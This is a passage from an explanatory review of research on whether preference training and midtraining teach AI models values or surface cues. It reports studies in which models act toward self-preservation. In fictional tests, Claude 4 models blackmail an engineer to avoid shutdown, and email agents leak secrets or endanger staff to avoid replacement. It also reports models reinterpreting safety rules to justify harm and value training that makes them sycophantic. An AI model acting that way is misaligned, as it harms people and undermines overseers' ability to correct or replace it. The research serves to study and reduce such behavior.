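| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All nine | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Every model scored below 0.50, the score expected from guessing. Size didn't help, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the larger model did slightly worse.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model made a mistake, because the examples don't determine what the user cares about. Both explanations predict every past choice, so a forecaster who starts out 70% confident that the user cares about style should still be 70% confident after 40 examples. This would explain why the models scored 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with the most. On this reading, the score measures what models assume about people before they see any choices.

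Some surface features may also matter more than the term "surface feature" suggests. In one example, a user compares a legal tool that adapts to its users with one that always works the same way. A buyer could reasonably care more about this difference than about whether the tool puts avoiding harm ahead of correcting past errors.

Even when the prompt told the models to follow the value, the average rose only to 0.33. The models did well when told which values the options expressed, so their difficulty seems to be inferring a value from choices. People who knew a user's value picked the matching option in 91% of 200 trials, but that doesn't show how often people would infer the value from the examples alone.

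The benchmark involves no preference training. The models read the examples in a prompt, and their weights stay the same. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the test reveals tendencies from earlier training, and they leave open whether further training could teach a model to follow the value. The nine models are now several generations old, and there appears to be no published rerun on models from 2026.

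Moya and colleagues' work on hotels and emojis is the closest counterpart that uses real preference training. Their trained models followed the substance more often than not, even when the surface cue pointed the other way, though the emoji training included ties meant to weaken that cue. The tasks differ from the benchmark in too many ways to credit training for this result, but it is a reason not to treat 0.30 as a prediction of what preference training produces.

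### Judges that know the user's values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the user's values in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer them. Each of its 288 imaginary users has one of 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and one of 16 sets of style preferences. A full profile contains about 200 statements about values, such as "God is not important in my life", and four about style, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The model receives the profile, a question and two responses, and picks the response that better suits the user.

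The team tested two Skywork reward models, which are classifiers trained on preference pairs, and four general language models prompted to act as judges. Given a full profile, even the best model chose correctly less than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, the best models were right more than 99% of the time, but the team had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given those statements alone. The gap therefore probably reflects how hard it is to find the relevant statement among 200 others.

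In the most relevant comparison, one response took the user's side on an issue in a style the user disliked, and the other used a style the user liked but took a stance that fit the user's values less well. Without instructions about which to prioritize, the six models favored style over values by 32.8 percentage points on average, or about two to one. The gap was largest for one of the Skywork classifiers, at 46.6 points. A strong preference for style remained when the profile had four statements of each kind, so the gap wasn't just due to the values being hard to find in a long profile.

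Whether this is an error depends partly on the two responses being compared. A religious user would probably not want a dismissive answer about faith just because it was brief. But sometimes the less fitting response was only more neutral than the other, and some users might accept that if they found it easier to read.

Information about values helped the large judges most, while the classifiers did better on pairs that differed in style. When the profile included values, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 to 4 points for a small Qwen model. It helped less when the profile covered only style. It didn't help a small Llama model or Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the team had turned off Gemini's built-in reasoning and limited the length of its answers. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini chose a response that affirmed faith for a nonreligious user, but when it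 reasoned before answering, it noted the user's statement about God and chose the response that acknowledged secular alternatives.

In the Deep Value Benchmark, by contrast, reasoning lowered the average from 0.30 to 0.25 and did not improve GPT-4.1 mini's score. The models' written reasoning often focused on the surface features. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a stated value, but not infer one from a list of choices.

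### Is a judge that reasons still a classifier?

A judge that reads two responses and answers "A" or "B" still sorts pairs into two classes. A teacher who marks essays as pass or fail also sorts them into two classes, but few people would think this describes how the teacher decides.

A reward model learns its standard from labeled pairs, so it may pick up any cue that predicts the labels. A prompted judge gets at least part of its standard from written instructions, which a developer can change without collecting new pairs. If the instruction is to prefer the answer that leaves a patient better able to decide about treatment, the judge can consider what the patient would learn from each answer. The developer doesn't first need comparisons that separate clarity from length, because the instruction already distinguishes them.

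Trained classifiers and prompted judges differ in degree. A trained classifier can also take a written standard as input, as the Skywork models did with users' profiles. A prompted judge brings biases from its own training. Without a profile, five of the six models in EVALUESTEER leaned toward longer responses, and all six tended to favor secular views. A judge can also cite a principle but base its decision on something else.

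If a developer trains a judge by rewarding verdicts that match annotators' choices, the shortcut argument applies again, because a matching verdict earns the reward whatever reasoning led to it. For a judge that applies a stated principle without such training, "classifier" still accurately describes the output, but the term no longer helps much in predicting which features will decide the verdict.

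### The same cheese, different values

Developers can also put the standard into words during training. In the cheese experiment described earlier, from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small Llama model read documents explaining the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the second's by a liking for American culture. The team calls this stage midtraining, and it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The first copy went on to favor cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second favored pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

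The models learned cheese preferences through supervised fine-tuning. They imitated an assistant that made statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie", and never trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models trained with DPO, or reward models, would generalize the same way.

A replication also found the effect to be less reliable than it first looked. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese data, or simply taught it the value directly. To separate these, they calculated

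interaction = T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how often a model's answers follow the value. Suppose a model favors affordable options 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the cheese data, 60% with the documents and 80% with both. The separate effects are 5 and 10 points, which would add up to 65%. The other 15 points come from the combination.

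Of the 12 such measurements, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In the Llama model, the combination mattered for the pro-American value but not for affordability. In three of the six models, the documents about American culture had a stronger effect without the cheese data than with it, so those models seem to have learned the value mainly from the documents. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once per condition, and some of the original materials weren't public, so the exact pattern may not be stable.

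### A few examples that disagree

Baines and colleagues also built a setting in which they could control how often two motives agreed. A model assigns crews to trading ships, and it can either pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a set of rules about skill and fair turns that ignores price. The team midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on documents describing one motive or the other, then fine-tuned every copy on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

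When the motives later conflicted, the copy given documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy given documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the examples fit both motives, and the documents determined which one each copy generalized. The effect here was large.

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with assignments that contradicted the motive in the documents. The first copy then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. The other copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

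Baines and colleagues take this as evidence that midtraining is brittle, a fair concern for a developer who relies on it. But the model also did roughly what a good learner should do. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they couldn't show which was correct. Of the two simple rules, only choosing the cheapest crew fit all 8,192 examples, and the model learned that rule instead of the value from the documents.

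The two versions of the charter model were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both had learned the rules, and their answers expressed a preference for the rules over profit about equally often. A model's stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of which motive guides its actions.

The team also tested whether models would follow parts of the charter without having been shown examples of them. They fine-tuned models on examples that clearly followed five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested the other two, which appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents, so the documents helped mainly with the clauses that had no examples,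 and only partly.

### Harmful behavior and the reasons against it

Li and colleagues also ran a more serious test than the cheese one, using scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can leak secrets or put an employee in danger to prevent this. They midtrained two Qwen models on documents explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations that contained no such scenarios. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, however, the second model's rate approached zero without any midtraining.

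Explanations also changed how models interpreted their rules. After training on rules alone, one model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate was 12% when the documents added more detailed rules and 2% when they explained the values behind the existing ones.

Conflicting examples had a large effect here too. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that conflicted with the documents, one midtrained Qwen model's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% they measured without midtraining.

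*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with similar behavior in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that most of the safety training had been chat-based RLHF data, which was enough for models used mainly for chat but did not carry over to agents that use tools. This is evidence from a commercial model that preference training on one kind of task can fail to teach a standard that covers another.

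To reduce misbehavior, the researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined a temptation much like the ones in the tests. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model used in RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think the preference model was a poor measure of good behavior in this setting, as one would expect if it had learned from chats.

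Adding the assistant's explanation of its ethical reasoning to the transcripts reduced misbehavior to about 3%. The actions were the same as before, so imitation of the right action can't explain the difference. A very different dataset worked just as well with far less text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never faces a temptation itself. This dataset also produced the best results on a broader test of misaligned behavior.

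The new answers may have been better in ways other than giving reasons. When the team skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%. That shows how much the content of the answers matters, but the rewriting could have improved their tone and judgment as well as their reasons.

Another result suggests that surface features can limit where a model applies a value. The researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the harmful requests used in reinforcement learning. The tools were never useful for the task, but training with these descriptions reduced misbehavior in the agent tests faster than training without them. One explanation is that the model's good behavior had partly depended on the input looking like an ordinary chat.

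Most of this work is again supervised fine-tuning, but a study of simulated robots tested adding reasons in reward learning. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested up to 2,000 plain comparisons per task against comparisons that came with a stated reason. It reports that more plain comparisons helped only slightly, because they mostly reinforced the model's reliance on irrelevant cues. When some of the comparisons included reasons, more data continued to improve the model's ability to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones.

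### Training on one value at a time

The most direct evidence about preference pairs comes from *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., October 2026). The researchers took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. For 49 of them, they found enough pairs in public preference datasets in which one response was clearly closer to the value. They collected 4,000 pairs for each of these values and used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each set. They repeated this with four pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each first fine-tuned on instructions unrelated to any of the values.

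The tests were dilemmas in which two values recommended different actions, and a language model scored which value each trained copy's action supported. Let a be how strongly a model supported a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ how strongly it did so afterward. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if support rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

Suppose a model's support for honesty was 0.60. If training on another value raises it to 0.70, that closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so G is 0.25. If training lowers it to 0.45, support has fallen by a quarter, so G is −0.25.

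Repeating this for every combination gives a generalization matrix with 49 trained values as rows and 66 measured values as columns. Training consistently increased support for the value it targeted. This is good evidence for the value-learning view, because the models were trained on ordinary preference pairs but tested on choosing actions in new dilemmas.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the rest of the matrix before training. They first compared written descriptions of the values, using an embedding model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one value affected the other. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two put all the combinations in the same order.)

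They also compared the model's internal representations of the values. For each value, they had the model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction for that value. The cosine similarity between two values' directions had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the matrix of training effects. Cosine similarity is symmetric, and no symmetric measure could have scored above about 0.89, because training on honesty can affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty.

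Activations probably did better because they reflect how the model applies a value, while a description gives only its abstract meaning. For example, honesty and respect for a user's independence have quite different definitions, but both might lead a model to give someone unwelcome facts and let them decide. If the model uses much the same activations in both cases, training on one value with DPO will tend to strengthen the other. Comparing the text of example responses also worked better than comparing descriptions, which fits this explanation.

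But the activations would also reflect any shared style. If honest answers and cautious answers both tend to be long and hedged, their directions will be similar partly for that reason, and the effects of training on one could spread to the other through the hedging. Scoring actions in dilemmas makes an effect of style alone less likely, since a longer or warmer answer doesn't by itself support honesty. A better test would hold length and tone fixed.

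Other work suggests that models learn style along with values. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on parts of preference datasets that expressed particular values. This strengthened related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any of the values tested also made them sound more human, more validating and more sycophantic. A model can therefore learn a value and a manner of speaking from the same examples, and the manner can undermine the value if it leads the model to flatter people.

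A model may also hold a set of values more firmly when it represents them similarly. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of a Qwen model with DPO, each on six values, and then inserted text that contradicted those values into the model's earlier turn in a conversation. Copies whose six values had more similar activation directions were more likely to return to their values in the next reply (rank correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this return.

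### When preference pairs teach a value

These experiments suggest that preference pairs can teach a value when the two responses clearly differ in it. Liu and colleagues selected pairs that clearly differed in a chosen value, and training moved the models toward that value. The synthetic pairs in *Value Drifts* had a similar effect on political stances, but DPO on ordinary pairs, which rarely differed in stance, mostly did not.

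A clear difference in the value isn't enough to teach it if another feature always differs too. In the ship experiment, 164 examples outweighed thousands that fit both motives, so a model may need only a few exceptions to tell the two apart. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which cue to worry about and can write pairs in which it misleads. But in ordinary preference data, annotators disagree on a quarter or more of the comparisons. If even a small share of their choices consistently rewards confidence over honesty, those choices may determine which of the two the model learns.

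Counterexamples in the preference data have to separate the value from the surface feature within the pairs, and balancing the feature's average may not do this. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs that cancel the average difference in style between chosen and rejected answers. The paper notes that a model can still learn to use style if style and factual content remain correlated across the pairs.

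When the preference pairs don't distinguish the value from the surface feature, which one the model generalizes depends on its existing tendencies. Models in the Deep Value Benchmark tended to generalize the surface feature, while documents and explanations moved other models toward the intended value. It is less clear how well this works when reinforcement learning follows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found that documents about the charter raised the rate at which a Gemma model followed it by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 points when the next step was reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

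The difference may come from what the training rewarded. Anthropic's training targeted harmlessness, so it favored the same behavior as the documents. In the ship task, the reward was the same whether the model followed the charter or looked for the cheapest crew, and choosing by price may have been easier to learn. When allowed to reason first, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew.
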